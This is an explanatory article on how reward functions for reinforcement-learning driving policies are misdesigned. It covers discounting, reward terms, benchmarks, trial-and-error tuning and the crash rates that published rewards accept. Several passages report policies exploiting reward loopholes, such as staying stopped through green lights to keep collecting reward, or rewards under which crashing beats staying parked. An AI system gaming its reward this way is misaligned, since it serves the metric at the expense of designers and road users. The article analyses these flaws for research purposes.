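# Reward misdesign in reinforcement learning for autonomous driving

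## How a driving policy is trained on a reward

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. In autonomous driving, the program controls a car, nearly always a simulated one during training, and engineers write the formula that calculates the reward from events on the road. The formula is misdesigned if a car that maximizes the reward drives in a way the engineers did not want. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) applied a set of simple checks to the rewards in 19 publications and found flaws in nearly all of them.

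### One short drive

Suppose a simulated car has to drive 300 metres along a street to a junction, past a parked van. At each time step of 0.1 seconds, the software receives the state, here the car's position, speed and distance to the van, and outputs an action, which is a steering angle and an amount of throttle or brake. The policy is the learned rule that maps what the car observes to what it does. In current work it is a neural network, which usually assigns a probability to each possible action. The software then picks an action at random according to those probabilities, so that it keeps trying alternatives during training.

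The simulator gives a reward after every step. Suppose the designers choose 1 point per metre driven and minus 100 for hitting anything. An episode is one run, which ends on arrival, a collision or a time limit. These events are called termination conditions. The return is the sum of the rewards over the episode. At 10 metres per second the car covers one metre per step, so a full drive without a collision takes 300 steps and has a return of 300. A car that hits the van halfway gains 150 points and loses 100, for a return of 50, while a car that never leaves the kerb gets 0.

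The reward is already flawed, because it gives 50 points for driving into the van and zero for staying parked, and hardly anyone asked to compare the two drives would rank them that way. Termination also matters as much as the stated penalty. The crash scores 250 points less than a clean drive, with 100 lost to the penalty and 150 to the metres the car no longer gets to drive.

Traffic varies from one drive to the next, so training aims to maximize the average return. The score of a policy π is J(π) = E[G(τ)], where τ is one drive and G(τ) is its return.

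Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm used in most large driving experiments of recent years, lets the current policy drive, then makes an action more probable if the return after it was higher than expected and less probable if it was lower. PPO also clips its objective so that a round of updates gains nothing by changing an action's probability by more than a set fraction, typically 10 or 20 per cent (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025, *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*). The procedure contains nothing specific to driving, so vans and junctions shape the policy only through their effect on the return.

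### Discounting and the ten-second horizon

Almost nobody trains on the plain sum. The usual practice is to shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

A common value is 0.99. Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, used it to train a policy in the CARLA driving simulator at ten steps per second. The weights 1, 0.99, 0.99² and so on add up to 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, so the policy in effect optimises over about 100 steps, or 10 seconds. The cut-off is gradual:

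| Delay before the reward | Steps | Weight at γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 10 | 0.90 |
| 10 seconds | 100 | 0.37 |
| 30 seconds | 300 | 0.05 |
| 1 minute | 600 | 0.002 |
| 5 minutes | 3,000 | less than a trillionth |

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines the horizon more strictly, as the number of steps needed to cover all but a chosen small share of the total weight. If that share is 5 per cent, the horizon is 299 steps, or about half a minute. The CARLA routes on which Jaeger and colleagues tested their policy are 1 to 2 kilometres long and take roughly four to seven minutes at its average speed of 16.4 km/h. By either definition, the horizon covers only a small part of the drive.

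A reward given only on arrival therefore has almost no influence on what the car does at the start. So designers reward progress at every step, and many add reward shaping, which is extra reward for behaviour they think will help learning.

Discounting also changes how a crash weighs against distance. If the street were 3 kilometres long, a clean drive would be worth 3,000 points without discounting, and the 100-point crash penalty would be a thirtieth of that. With γ = 0.99, the rest of the drive is never worth more than 100 points, the same as the penalty. Training on the discounted return should therefore make the policy more cautious about a crash in the next second than training on the plain sum would, but almost indifferent to a crash that its present choices will cause five minutes later.

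Changing γ can change the best policy even when the rewards stay the same. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a fork whose right branch gives rewards of 0, 50 and then −50. The discounted value of that branch is 50γ − 50γ², which is 12.5 at γ = 0.5 and about 0.5 at γ = 0.99. The best policy goes right when γ is moderate and left when γ is very small or very large.

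*Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada and colleagues, 2019) also interprets γ as equivalent to the probability that the episode continues for one more step. At ten steps per second, a γ of 0.99 would then mean that every drive has a one per cent chance of ending each tenth of a second, for reasons unrelated to traffic. Real drives don't end this way, but discounting has a practical purpose. Returns far in the future vary a great deal and are hard to learn from, and *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes discounting as a way to reduce that variance while biasing the objective.

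Knox and colleagues therefore treat discounting as part of the solution method and leave it out when they judge a reward. This seems right as a rule for judging, but in practice the discount can take the place of a reward term. For example, the CaRL reward has no term for arriving sooner, and Jaeger and colleagues justify the omission by noting that the discount already makes early reward worth more.

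The horizon in seconds also depends on the time step. *DriveZero* (2026), a technical report from the carmaker Xiaomi, uses the same discount factor of 0.99 at five steps per second, which doubles the horizon to 20 seconds. Its test scenes last 15 seconds, so very little falls outside the horizon.

### A faulty reward or a good reward poorly optimised

When a trained car drives badly, the reward favours the bad driving, training failed to maximise the reward, or both. The fault can be diagnosed by comparing the return of what the car did with the return of what it should have done, both calculated under the reward used in training. If the bad driving has the higher return, the reward is at fault, and more training will only entrench the behaviour. If the good driving has the higher return, training failed to find it.

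If the car in the example learns to stay parked, the problem is in the training, because the reward correctly scores staying parked at 0 and a clean drive at 300. The early policy probably crashed so often that standing still was the best it had tried. The reward would have a loophole, however, if the street had a roundabout and there were no time limit. A car could then collect 600 points by circling for 600 metres without ever reaching the junction. A better algorithm would not fix this, because circling would score twice as much as the proper drive.

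For real policies, Knox and colleagues recommend taking an observed drive that shows the unwanted behaviour, changing it as little as possible to remove that behaviour, and comparing the returns of the two drives. Published work often omits the returns needed for this comparison. Only three of the eight papers with shaped rewards that they studied closely reported them. Most compared policies on other measures, so it is unclear how much the reward contributed to frequent collisions and how much imperfect training did.

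In an experiment by Jaeger and colleagues, the reward and the optimisation were both at fault. They trained policies in CARLA on the reward of an earlier system, Roach, which adds up terms for speed, position and orientation. Raising the number of samples in each gradient step from 256 to 1,024 cut the driving score from 34 out of 100 to 2. Since the reward was the same both times, the drop was a failure of optimisation. But the reward had made that failure easy, because a car that stood still earned high reward for position and orientation and lost out only on speed. With the team's own simpler reward, the same increase in samples raised the score from 21 to 38.

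The Roach reward also gave a car points for being stopped at a red light, and some policies learned to stay stopped through the green and wait for the next red. In many training runs the policy eventually dropped this habit, though converged policies still slowed down when approaching a green light. So even if a designer compares returns and finds that the reward ranks drives correctly, training can still get stuck.

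### Reward terms, simulators and scores

Goodhart's law says that a measure which tracks what people want tends to stop tracking it once someone optimises for the measure. Driving rewards combine several such measures, usually from four families:

- Safety terms deduct points for collisions and sometimes for near misses.
- Progress terms pay for distance along the route or for reaching the goal.
- Comfort terms deduct for hard acceleration and for jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes.
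- Traffic-rule terms deduct for red lights, stop signs or speeding.

Designers usually combine these terms into a weighted-sum reward by multiplying each one by a chosen weight and adding the results.

Four simulators and benchmarks recur in this research. Their scores measure the finished policy's performance, regardless of the reward used to train it.

- CARLA is an open-source 3D simulator of towns and highways. Its route completion is the share of the route driven, and its driving score multiplies that share by a penalty factor for each infraction, so that 80 per cent of a route with one infraction at a factor of 0.65 gives 52.
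- nuPlan runs 15-second scenes from recorded real traffic and scores them from 0 to 100 on a weighted average of progress, time-to-collision, speed-limit compliance and comfort, with zero for an at-fault collision.
- NAVSIM takes a planned path, simulates it for a few seconds without letting the planner revise it, and scores safety, comfort and progress.
- PufferDrive reduces traffic to simple objects on a map so that policies can train fast, at about 300,000 steps per second on one graphics processor according to its developers, Cornelisse, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *PufferDrive 2.0*.

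*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) reports that PufferDrive runs roughly 9,000 times as many steps per second as nuPlan. A method that learns from hundreds of millions of steps depends on such speed.

Scores are also open to Goodhart's law. Before NAVSIM, a common test measured how far a planned path strayed from the one a human driver had taken. KE:SAI's *Making Progress Measurable* (2026), written by NAVSIM's makers, uses a recorded drive at 100 km/h to show how this test can mislead. A car that stays in its lane but slows to 70 km/h has an average error of 18.75 metres. A car that keeps its speed but swerves 1.8 metres, off the road, has an error of 0.90 metres, so it appears about twenty times better. On a simplified NAVSIM score, the slower car gets 0.70 and the swerving car gets zero.

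The newer scores still differ in what they penalize. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, note that CARLA penalizes running a red light nearly as much as hitting another vehicle, while nuPlan's score leaves out red-light violations. A high score on either benchmark is evidence of good driving only as that benchmark defines it.

### Where driving research used reinforcement learning in 2025 and 2026

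Most of the work concerns planners, the software that decides how the car moves, given a description of the road and traffic. Several groups train planners from random network weights. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues at Apple trained theirs without human driving data, using 1.6 billion kilometres of simulated self-play, in which copies of one policy drive all the vehicles. The CaRL planner learned from 300 million samples in CARLA and reached a driving score of 64, compared with 22 for the best earlier reinforcement-learning planner and 73 for a hand-written rule-based planner on the same routes.

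Xiaomi's planner took about 21 hours to train on 96 graphics processors. In nuPlan's non-reactive mode, where other vehicles repeat their recorded movements, it scores 95.16 on the most widely used set of scenes, compared with 93.53 for a replay of the human drivers. *DriveZero* also reports tests on a small fleet in real traffic, but gives no collision or intervention rates. PlusAI's *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes broadly similar training for trucks.

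Other groups start with a planner trained to imitate human drivers and improve it with reinforcement learning, as in *PlannerRFT* (2026). In the comparison published in *DriveZero*, PlannerRFT scores 84.46 on the same nuPlan scenes when other vehicles react to the car, while Xiaomi's planner scores 94.25. The two planners differ in many ways besides their starting point, so the gap does not show which approach is better. *SPACeR* (2025) combines the approaches by training through self-play and adding a reward for resembling a model of human driving.

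What the reward must include depends partly on how training starts. Lu and colleagues' *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2023) combined imitation with a reward that only penalized collisions and leaving the road. Jaeger and colleagues observe that in traffic that reacts to the car, never moving would be optimal under that reward. The policy learned to drive anyway, partly because it was also trained to imitate people and partly because the surrounding traffic was replayed from a recording and would hit a stationary car. A planner that starts from random weights in reactive traffic has neither influence, so its reward must provide the incentive to move.

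## What published driving rewards contain and how they were chosen

Most published reward functions for driving penalize collisions and reward speed, but few have a term for traffic rules or a smooth ride. Designers usually chose the weights by trying values until the car drove acceptably. This evidence comes from three surveys of differing breadth and depth.

Knox and colleagues made the most detailed study of published driving rewards. They collected every paper on reinforcement learning for driving that they could find at leading robotics and machine-learning venues, and added some from venues that specialize in autonomous driving. From these 19 papers they arbitrarily picked 10 and reconstructed each paper's reward in full, mostly by writing to its authors.

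Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, sorted reward terms into safety, progress, comfort and traffic rules, and examined how papers combine them. They do not say how they selected the papers. Their review includes five of the ten rewards that Knox and colleagues reconstructed, so the two surveys are not independent.

Delavari and colleagues covered the most ground, with about 100 papers that train a single car in CARLA. Their review lists the papers that use each reward term, and counting the entries gives this distribution:

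| Reward term | Papers |
|---|---|
| Collisions | 72 |
| Speed close to a desired value | 59 |
| Distance from the lane centre or planned path | 38 |
| Heading aligned with the lane | 31 |
| Reaching the goal | 26 |
| Large or abrupt steering | 21 |
| Distance travelled towards the goal | 14 |
| Traffic-rule infractions | 7 |
| Jerk | 4 |

Speed is a much more common reward term than distance towards the goal, although it is a poor measure of progress. Abouelazm and colleagues point out that a car can collect a speed reward while driving away from its destination. Counts of how often terms appear leave out their weights, and a reward can include a collision penalty that is too small to matter.

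### Three formulas and their units

Dosovitskiy and colleagues introduced the CARLA simulator in *CARLA* (2017) and trained a car in it on this reward:

r = 1000(dₜ₋₁ − dₜ) + 0.05(vₜ − vₜ₋₁) − 0.00002(cₜ − cₜ₋₁) − 2(sₜ − sₜ₋₁) − 2(oₜ − oₜ₋₁)

Here d is the remaining distance to the goal in kilometres, so the first term gives 1 point per metre of progress. The speed v is in km/h, and c is the accumulated collision damage. The last two terms use the fractions of the car's footprint on the sidewalk (s) and in the opposite lane (o).

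Every term in the CARLA reward measures a change since the previous step. Without discounting, the intermediate values cancel when the rewards are summed over a drive, leaving only the first and last. A car that mounts the sidewalk loses 2 points and gets them back when it leaves, however far it drove there, so the reward does little to discourage driving on the sidewalk. In tests with traffic in the training town, the car averaged 0.75 km between sidewalk infractions and 0.18 km between opposite-lane infractions. The CARLA team attributed its weak results to brittle algorithms, limited tuning, the difficulty of the task and a lack of data augmentation, and did not discuss the reward as a possible cause.

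The size of the collision penalty is uncertain because the 2017 paper gives no unit for damage. Knox and colleagues assumed a scale from 0 to 1. On that scale, a car that is wrecked loses 0.00002 points, the same amount it gains by moving 0.02 millimetres. Later documentation for the CARLA simulator, *Measurements*, instead defines collision intensity as an accumulated impulse in kg·m/s. A 1,500 kg car that hits a wall at 10 metres per second and stops would then register about 15,000 and lose 0.3 points, equal to 30 centimetres of progress. But CARLA adopted that unit only in *release 0.8.0* (2018). If the older unit was based on centimetres, the car would have lost 30 points in the same crash. Even that is small compared with the roughly 770 points earned for progress on the longer training-town routes, which averaged 770 metres.

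The trained car hit pedestrians once per 17.8 km and other cars once per 0.58 km. The CARLA team suggested that a large penalty for hitting pedestrians could explain the difference, but the printed reward formula has no separate weight for pedestrian collisions.

Chen, Yuan and Tomizuka's 2019 reward for urban driving, which Knox and colleagues reproduce, pays for speed at every 0.1-second step:

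r = min(v, 10 − v) − 0.5α² − 10·[collision] − 1·[off lane] − 0.1

The speed v is in metres per second and the steering angle α is in radians. Each bracket equals 1 if the event occurs and 0 otherwise, and "off lane" means more than 2 metres from the route. The speed term peaks at 5 metres per second (18 km/h), where the car gains 5 points per step, or 10 per metre. The collision penalty therefore equals the reward for driving one metre at that speed. The constant deduction of 0.1 is meant to encourage the car to reach the goal quickly, but it is only 2 per cent of the peak speed reward.

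A year later, *Interpretable End-to-end Urban Autonomous Driving with Latent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), also from Chen's group, raised the collision weight from 10 to 200. Its reward gives 1 point per step for each metre per second and deducts a flat 10 points above 8 metres per second. The collision penalty now equals the reward from 25 steps at the speed limit, up from two steps in the earlier version. However, the flat deduction creates a new problem, because on a straight road a car doing more than 18 metres per second (65 km/h) scores higher per step than one that keeps to the limit of 29 km/h.

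Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde's 2020 reward pays the car for matching a reference drive:

r = r_speed + 0.5·r_dist + 0.5·r_heading

- r_speed is 1 − |desired speed − actual speed|/40, with speeds in km/h.
- r_dist falls from 0 on the planned path to −1 at 2 metres from it.
- r_heading falls from 0 to −1 as the heading error reaches 10 degrees on a straight section or 25 degrees in a turn.

A program sets the desired speed from nearby traffic lights and obstacles, so a car stopped at a red light can receive the full reward. Perfect driving earns 1 point per 0.1-second step, however far the car travels. A collision or other failure ends the episode and subtracts 1 point, the value of one perfect step. The main deterrent is the loss of later reward, which is worth up to 100 points at the paper's discount factor of 0.99. A car that stands still when it should be doing 30 km/h still earns 0.25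 points per step, so the designers end the episode when the car stops for no reason.

### Sums, switches and the length of a time step

Abouelazm and colleagues cite 13 papers that add up the reward terms without weighting them, 9 that multiply each term by a hand-tuned weight first, 5 that switch between rewards according to the situation, and 1 that ranks its objectives in strict order.

They criticize plain sums for giving safety and progress the same weight, but the balance depends on how many points each event gains or loses, so the two are weighted equally only if the terms have similar sizes. They class Chen's 2019 reward as a plain sum, yet the 10 in its collision term works exactly as a weight would.

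A switching reward might give points for speed on an open road and for standing still at a red light. This avoids the need for one set of weights that suits both situations, but someone has to write the switching conditions, which Abouelazm and colleagues expect to multiply in realistic traffic. A related design from Wang and colleagues (2020), listed in the Knox appendix, uses one formula while the car is driving and fixed amounts when the episode ends. The car gains 100 points for reaching the goal and loses 50 for a collision or for running out of time, 10 for running a red light and 1 for being in the wrong lane. A car that is sure to be late therefore loses little more by crashing.

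The length of the time step matters because some terms pay per step and others per event. If Chen's 2019 formula stays the same while the step changes, a car driving at 5 metres per second faces quite different trade-offs:

| Time step | Speed reward per metre | Driving worth one collision penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 20 points | 0.5 m |
| 0.1 s | 10 points | 1 m |
| 0.2 s | 5 points | 2 m |

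The usual fix is to define such terms per second and multiply them by the step length. The distance term in the 2017 CARLA reward doesn't need this, since a metre earns 1 point however many steps it takes.

### Eight checks for a reward

Knox and colleagues turned the faults they found into eight checks:

| Check | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe shaping | The reward pays for behaviour rather than outcomes, with no assurance that this is harmless |
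| 2. Preference order | It ranks two drives the opposite way from people |
| 3. Risk tolerance | It accepts a higher crash risk than people do |
| 4. Learnable loopholes | It encourages a bad habit seen in trained policies |
| 5. Missing terms | It ignores an outcome that people care about |
| 6. Redundant terms | It counts the same outcome more than once |
| 7. Trial-and-error design | Designers adjusted it to improve a learner's performance |
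| 8. Incomplete specification | The paper omits the reward, discount factor, termination conditions or time step |

A reward that fails any of the first five checks has a flaw, while failing any of the last three is a warning. In Knox and colleagues' earlier version, missing terms also counted only as a warning.

### Missing and redundant terms

A reward that omits an outcome gives it a weight of zero. Knox and colleagues list eight outcomes: progress, driving time, collisions, obeying the law, fuel, vehicle wear, passenger experience and effects outside the vehicle. They judge that all ten rewards they reconstructed omit at least one. They call this judgement highly subjective because, for example, a penalty on acceleration might partly cover both fuel and comfort.

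Time, collisions and progress were the most common components of published driving rewards. Isele and colleagues' 2018 reward for crossing intersections has only these three: −0.01 per step, −10 for a collision and +1 for getting across. It is easy to understand, but it favors braking gently or giving way only when doing so avoids a crash or saves time.

Abouelazm and colleagues cite nine papers with no comfort term. The fullest definition of comfort they found covers right of way, acceleration and jerk, and none of the rewards they reviewed includes all of these. They also found that the rewards consistently omit fuel efficiency and cost. Two papers penalize hard braking, but this penalty might discourage an emergency stop.

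The missing terms are also hard to define well. Knox and colleagues considered measuring progress as the share of the route completed. Suppose one taxi service always drops passengers off halfway, while another completes half of its trips and cancels the rest before they start. Both average 50 per cent, but Knox and colleagues would much rather use the second. Penalties for breaking the law are just as hard to define, since they can take the form of fines, lost time or imprisonment.

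Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every reward term in money, so that the terms can be added without arbitrary weights. Some prices already exist, such as the $11.6 million that the US Department of Transportation set as the value of a statistical life in 2020. Using money would at least make the trade-offs explicit, though someone would still have to price a jerky ride or a missed appointment.

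Redundant terms are a subtler problem. If one term penalizes collisions and another penalizes repair costs, damage to the car counts twice. Knox and colleagues recommend separating the shared part or removing it from one of the terms.

*Enhance Sample Efficiency and Robustness of End-to-end Urban Autonomous Driving* (2022) extends Chen's 2020 reward. It keeps the original's 1-point deduction for being too far out of the lane, with a threshold of 2 metres, and adds a penalty for every metre from the lane centre. It also has two steering penalties, 5α² and 0.2|α|v². At 8 metres per second and a steering angle of 0.1 radians, the first is 0.05 points and the second is 1.28, so doubling the weight of the first would barely change how the car steers at that speed. The second term has its own purpose, which is to approximate sideways acceleration, but a designer who looks at either weight alone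 will misjudge the total penalty on steering.

### What papers leave out

Only one of the ten papers thoroughly described its reward, discount factor, termination conditions and time step. Knox and colleagues had to ask the other nine papers' authors for the missing details, and some authors no longer had them. The CARLA paper's first author only suspected that the discount factor was 0.99.

Min and colleagues' 2019 highway reward gives up to 1 point per simulator frame and deducts 10 for a collision. How strongly this discourages crashes depends on how long a frame lasts, which the first author did not know. Knox and colleagues assumed 30 frames per second, in which case a collision cancels the reward from a third of a second of driving at top speed. At 10 frames per second, it would cancel the reward from a full second.

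*CIRL* (2018), the one complete paper, used a discount factor of 0.9 with steps of 0.1 seconds, so its discount weights add up to 10 steps, or one second. At 60 km/h a car covers about 17 metres in that time, which is usually less than it needs to stop. Discounting shrinks the 100-point penalty for hitting a vehicle to about 35 points one second before impact, when braking may already be too late.

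Knox and colleagues suspect that incomplete descriptions go together with badly designed rewards, though they did not test this.

### Tuning by trial and error

Eight teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had used trial and error. They wrote down a sum of terms, trained a policy, watched it drive, changed the weights or terms, and repeated this until they were satisfied.

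Designing rewards by trial and error has some benefits. Knox and colleagues found no blatantly catastrophic loopholes in the driving papers' reward functions, and they think this may be because designers noticed and patched them. They also accept trial and error for designing shaping rewards that are kept separate from the true reward, and when watching the car changes the designer's mind about what good driving is.

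They object to changing the definition of the task so that a particular algorithm does well on it. The changed definition may not work with another algorithm or a longer training run, and comparisons between algorithms will favour the one used for tuning.

Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, tested this concern. They surveyed 24 reinforcement-learning experts and found that 92 per cent had used trial and error to design their most recent reward. They then ran experiments in a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it is not thirsty, and at each step it has a 10 per cent chance of becoming thirsty. Its true score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it is not hungry.

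A reward in this world consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. The team compared 5,196 rewards. They trained agents with discount factors of 0.99, 0.8 and 0.5, two learning rates and several algorithms, usually with 10 agents per setting. Some rewards that led to high true scores in one setting led to low scores in another. When the team ranked the rewards by true score, the rankings from different settings were largely uncorrelated.

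In a second study, 30 experts chose an algorithm, its settings and a reward for the same kind of task. Of these experts, 68 per cent overfit their reward, meaning that it suited their own algorithm or settings but did worse than an alternative reward across a wider range of algorithms and settings. Fifty-three per cent wrote a reward whose best policy did not do the task as intended.

A common mistake was to score each situation by how good it seemed, although the algorithm maximizes the sum of the scores over time. Suppose an expert gives 1 point for not being hungry, 0.8 for being hungry but not thirsty, and −1 for being both hungry and thirsty. Each score looks sensible, but an agent that stays beside the water and keeps drinking earns nearly 0.8 most of the time, which can add up to more than it would earn by repeatedly walking to the food and back.

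A grid world is far simpler than traffic, so these percentages do not carry over to driving teams. Still, the experts failed on a task with four reward values and an agreed score, and driving has many more terms and no agreed score. The CaRL experiments provide some direct evidence from driving. The Roach reward beat the team's simpler reward with few samples per gradient step but did far worse with many. A designer who tuned at only one of these settings could easily have picked the wrong reward for the other.

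### Rewards written by language models

Some researchers now use language models to tune rewards. *DriveMind* (2025) describes REvolve, a system in which a language model writes candidate rewards as Python code. The system scores the candidates on a small set of human-annotated drives, and an evolutionary algorithm selects the best. A variant, REvolve-auto, labels its own drives and gives the model summaries of the policy's performance. The model then revises the code, and the process repeats for several rounds.

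According to *DriveMind*, these rewards are often unconventional but effective. It also warns that the model may write invalid or overfitted code and that the automatic variant may reinforce unintended biases.

REvolve-auto mostly automates trial and error, following the same cycle as the eight driving teams with a model in place of the engineer. This can save a lot of work, but trying more candidate rewards also raises the chance of finding one that happens to suit the algorithm used in the search. If Booth and colleagues' results hold for driving, the chosen reward may do poorly if the discount factor or learning rate changes. Booth and colleagues suggest searching for the reward and the other training choices together, whereas most automated methods settle the reward first.

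The human annotations in the basic version of REvolve improve on judging a reward only by the policy it produces, because they test whether the drives it scores highly are the ones people consider good. But choosing the drives and annotators then becomes part of the design problem. A small set of drives may contain no near misses or emergency stops, for example, and then the annotations can't guide the search toward code that handles them well.

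*DriveVLM-RL* (2026) scores scenes with models instead of hand-written code. It describes manual reward design as labour-intensive, error-prone and hard to generalize. The system uses CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a text, to compare the road scene with contrasting descriptions. A larger vision-language model can interpret changing situations, but it is slower, so rewards are calculated separately from the driving simulation to avoid delaying it. The system then combines both signals with measurements of the vehicle's state. The designers no longer have to express every hazard as a formula, but they still have to choose the descriptions and how to combine the signals, and a poor choice can misdirect the policy just as a bad weight can.

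Designers can check a reward without relying on a particular training algorithm, whether a person or a program wrote it. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) introduces a metric that compares a person's preferences between sets of drives with the preferences implied by the reward. The metric is close to the second of the eight checks, but it gives a degree of agreement instead of a pass or fail. A team could use it to reject generated rewards before spending computing time on them, ideally with drives that the search had not used. According to the paper, the metric can mislead designers if the stated preferences do not reflect what the person really believes.

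## How many collisions a reward accepts for a kilometre of progress

Any reward function that gives credit for driving and penalizes crashes sets a rate at which progress offsets collisions, whether or not its designers meant to set one. Knox and colleagues calculated this rate for nine of the ten reward functions they reconstructed. The tenth came from a task in which collisions appear to be impossible. Under seven of the nine, a drive that is sure to end in a crash scores higher than not driving. Even under the strictest of the nine, driving would score higher than not driving for a car that crashes about 2,000 times as often as a drunk teenager.

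### Crashing halfway against staying parked

The test compares a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Knox and colleagues presume that all stakeholders would prefer the parked car, so a reward that gives the crash a higher return is faulty.

For the 2017 CARLA reward they assumed a 1 km route, a speed of 60 km/h, total damage on a scale from 0 to 1, and a car that is fully in the opposite lane on impact. The crash then returns

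500 × 1 + 0.05 × 60 − 0.00002 × 1 − 2 × 1 = 501

The parked car scores 0 because every term in the reward measures a change, and nothing changes while it is parked. The uncertainty about the unit of damage makes little difference. Even if the unit was based on centimetres, a 1,500 kg car stopped dead from 60 km/h would lose only 50 points, so the car that crashes would still score 451, compared with 0 for the parked car.

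The other six failures include a reward by Jaritz and colleagues (2018) for a racing video game, which Knox and colleagues say should not be held to real-world safety standards. These are the estimated returns of the seven:

| Reward | Crash halfway | Parked | Clean drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, 2017 | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| CIRL, 2018 | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| Jaritz, 2018 (racing game) | 532,980 | 0 | 1,065,960 |
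| Chen, 2019 | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Min, 2019 | about 670 | 0 | about 1,355 |
| Wang, 2020 | 175 | −3,711 | 550 |
| Toromanoff, 2020 | 599 | 25 | 1,200 |

A crash penalty can look large and still fail to deter crashes. In the CIRL calculation, the car loses 1,100 points in a crash, 100 for the collision and 1,000 for a second in the opposite lane. At 60 km/h, it regains those points by driving 31 metres.

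A car trained with a reward that fails the test won't necessarily seek out crashes, since a clean drive scores about twice as much or more. The ranking matters when the car can't count on a clean drive, for example in thick fog or because its policy is poor. The car trained in *CARLA* couldn't count on one. Its separate figures for hitting cars, pedestrians and static objects in the training town combine to about one collision every 240 metres, which still scored better under its reward than staying parked.

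### The indifference point

Two rewards pass the test, and for these Knox and colleagues asked how much crash risk it takes before driving is worth no more than staying parked. If a share p of drives succeed and the rest crash halfway, driving and parking have equal value when

G_idle = p·G_success + (1 − p)·G_crash

which gives

p = (G_idle − G_crash) / (G_success − G_crash)

The collision risk at the indifference point is 1 − p. To turn this into a distance, note that each crash comes with p/(1 − p) successful drives, plus the half drive that ended in the crash:

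km per collision = (p/(1 − p) + 0.5) × path length in km

One of the two is the intersection reward (+1 for crossing, −10 for a collision, −0.01 per step) from Isele, Rahimi and colleagues (2017), in *Navigating Occluded Intersections with Autonomous Vehicles using Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Each step lasts 0.2 seconds. Knox and colleagues assumed a crossing six lanes wide, or about 20 metres, that takes 4 seconds, and a time limit of 20 seconds:

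- Success: 1 − 20 × 0.01 = 0.8
- Crash halfway: −10 − 10 × 0.01 = −10.1
- Parked until time runs out: −100 × 0.01 = −1

A car that attempts the crossing has the same expected return as one that never sets off when its probability of success is p = (−1 + 10.1)/(0.8 + 10.1) = 0.835, or about one crash in every six crossings. That is about 5.06 successful crossings per crash. Adding half a path length for the crossing that ends in the crash gives 5.56 path lengths, or 0.11 km per collision.

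The other reward comes from LeTS-Drive (Cai, Luo and colleagues, 2019), a planner for driving through crowds of pedestrians in which neural networks guide a search over possible futures. It deducts 0.1 points per time step, another 0.1 whenever the car speeds up or slows down, and 1000 × (v² + 0.5) for a collision at speed v. There is no reward for arriving, so every return is negative. Knox and colleagues give a return of −31.42 for a successful 40-metre drive and −120 for staying parked for the full two minutes. They arrive at p = 0.9617 and 1.02 km per collision.

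Their appendix misstates the return of the crash as −515.71, in both the preprint and the 2023 journal version. At the average speed they assumed, 1.35 metres per second, the formula gives about −2,342. The printed figure is the result for a collision at zero speed. Only that number seems to be wrong, because p = 0.9617 and 1.02 km both follow from −2,342, whereas −515.71 would have led to 0.20 km.

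### Comparison with human drivers

Knox and colleagues compared these distances with police-reported crash rates in the United States. Of the age groups they considered, drivers aged 50 to 60 go the furthest between collisions and drivers aged 16 and 17 go the shortest distance. For a drunk 16- or 17-year-old, they multiplied the teenage crash risk by 37, an estimate for blood alcohol of 0.08 per cent or more. They state that LeTS-Drive's reward accepts about 2,000 times this driver's crash rate, which implies roughly 2,000 km per collision for the drunk teenager and 75,000 km for a sober one.

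They read these figures as very rough bounds on what American society tolerates, since it lets 16-year-olds drive and forbids drunk driving. The bounds are rough partly because the law lets teenagers drive for reasons other than their current safety, such as the need to learn. But the gap is so large that the choice of human benchmark hardly matters.

An indifference point is the worst driving that earns as much reward as not driving, and a trained policy can do far better. In four of the five intersection scenarios without blocked views, Isele and colleagues recorded 7 collisions in 40,000 runs with their better policy, which only chose when to set off. At about 20 metres per crossing, that is one collision per 114 km, a thousand times the distance at the indifference point. Crashing instead of succeeding lowers the total reward by about 11 points, and each step of waiting lowers it by 0.01,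 so waiting up to 2.2 seconds is worthwhile if it lowers the collision risk by one percentage point. In light traffic, a safe gap may appear within a few seconds.

When crossing safely took longer, the same reward favoured a policy with many more crashes. In a second experiment, Isele and colleagues blocked the car's view, doubled the traffic density, stopped other cars from braking for it and raised the time limit to 60 seconds. With 30-metre obstructions, a learned policy that could creep forward before going crashed in 7.1 per cent of runs and took 11.7 seconds when it succeeded. A hand-written rule based on time-to-collision never crashed, but it took 28.6 seconds and ran out of time in 16 per cent of runs. These figures give an average undiscounted return of about −0.4 for the learned policy and −0.8 for the rule, so the reward ranks a car that crashes on one crossing in 14 above a slower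 car that never crashes.

A badly trained policy can also crash more often than is worthwhile under its reward. With 60-metre obstructions, the policy that could only wait or go crashed in 37 per cent of runs. Its average return was below the −3 it would have received for waiting the whole minute.

### The penalty needed for human-level safety

Knox and colleagues did not run their formula backwards, but doing so shows how far the published penalties are from a human standard. Suppose a designer wants Isele's reward to require 800,000 km per collision, a target on the order of what experienced human drivers achieve. A successful crossing is worth 1.8 points more than staying parked (0.8 against −1) and covers 0.02 km, so driving gains 90 points per kilometre. The crash has to cancel the gain from 800,000 km:

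800,000 × 90 = 72 million points

The reward for success is still 1 point, and the original penalty was 10. The same calculation gives about 800 million points for the 2017 CARLA reward, compared with 0.00002 in the crash-halfway calculation.

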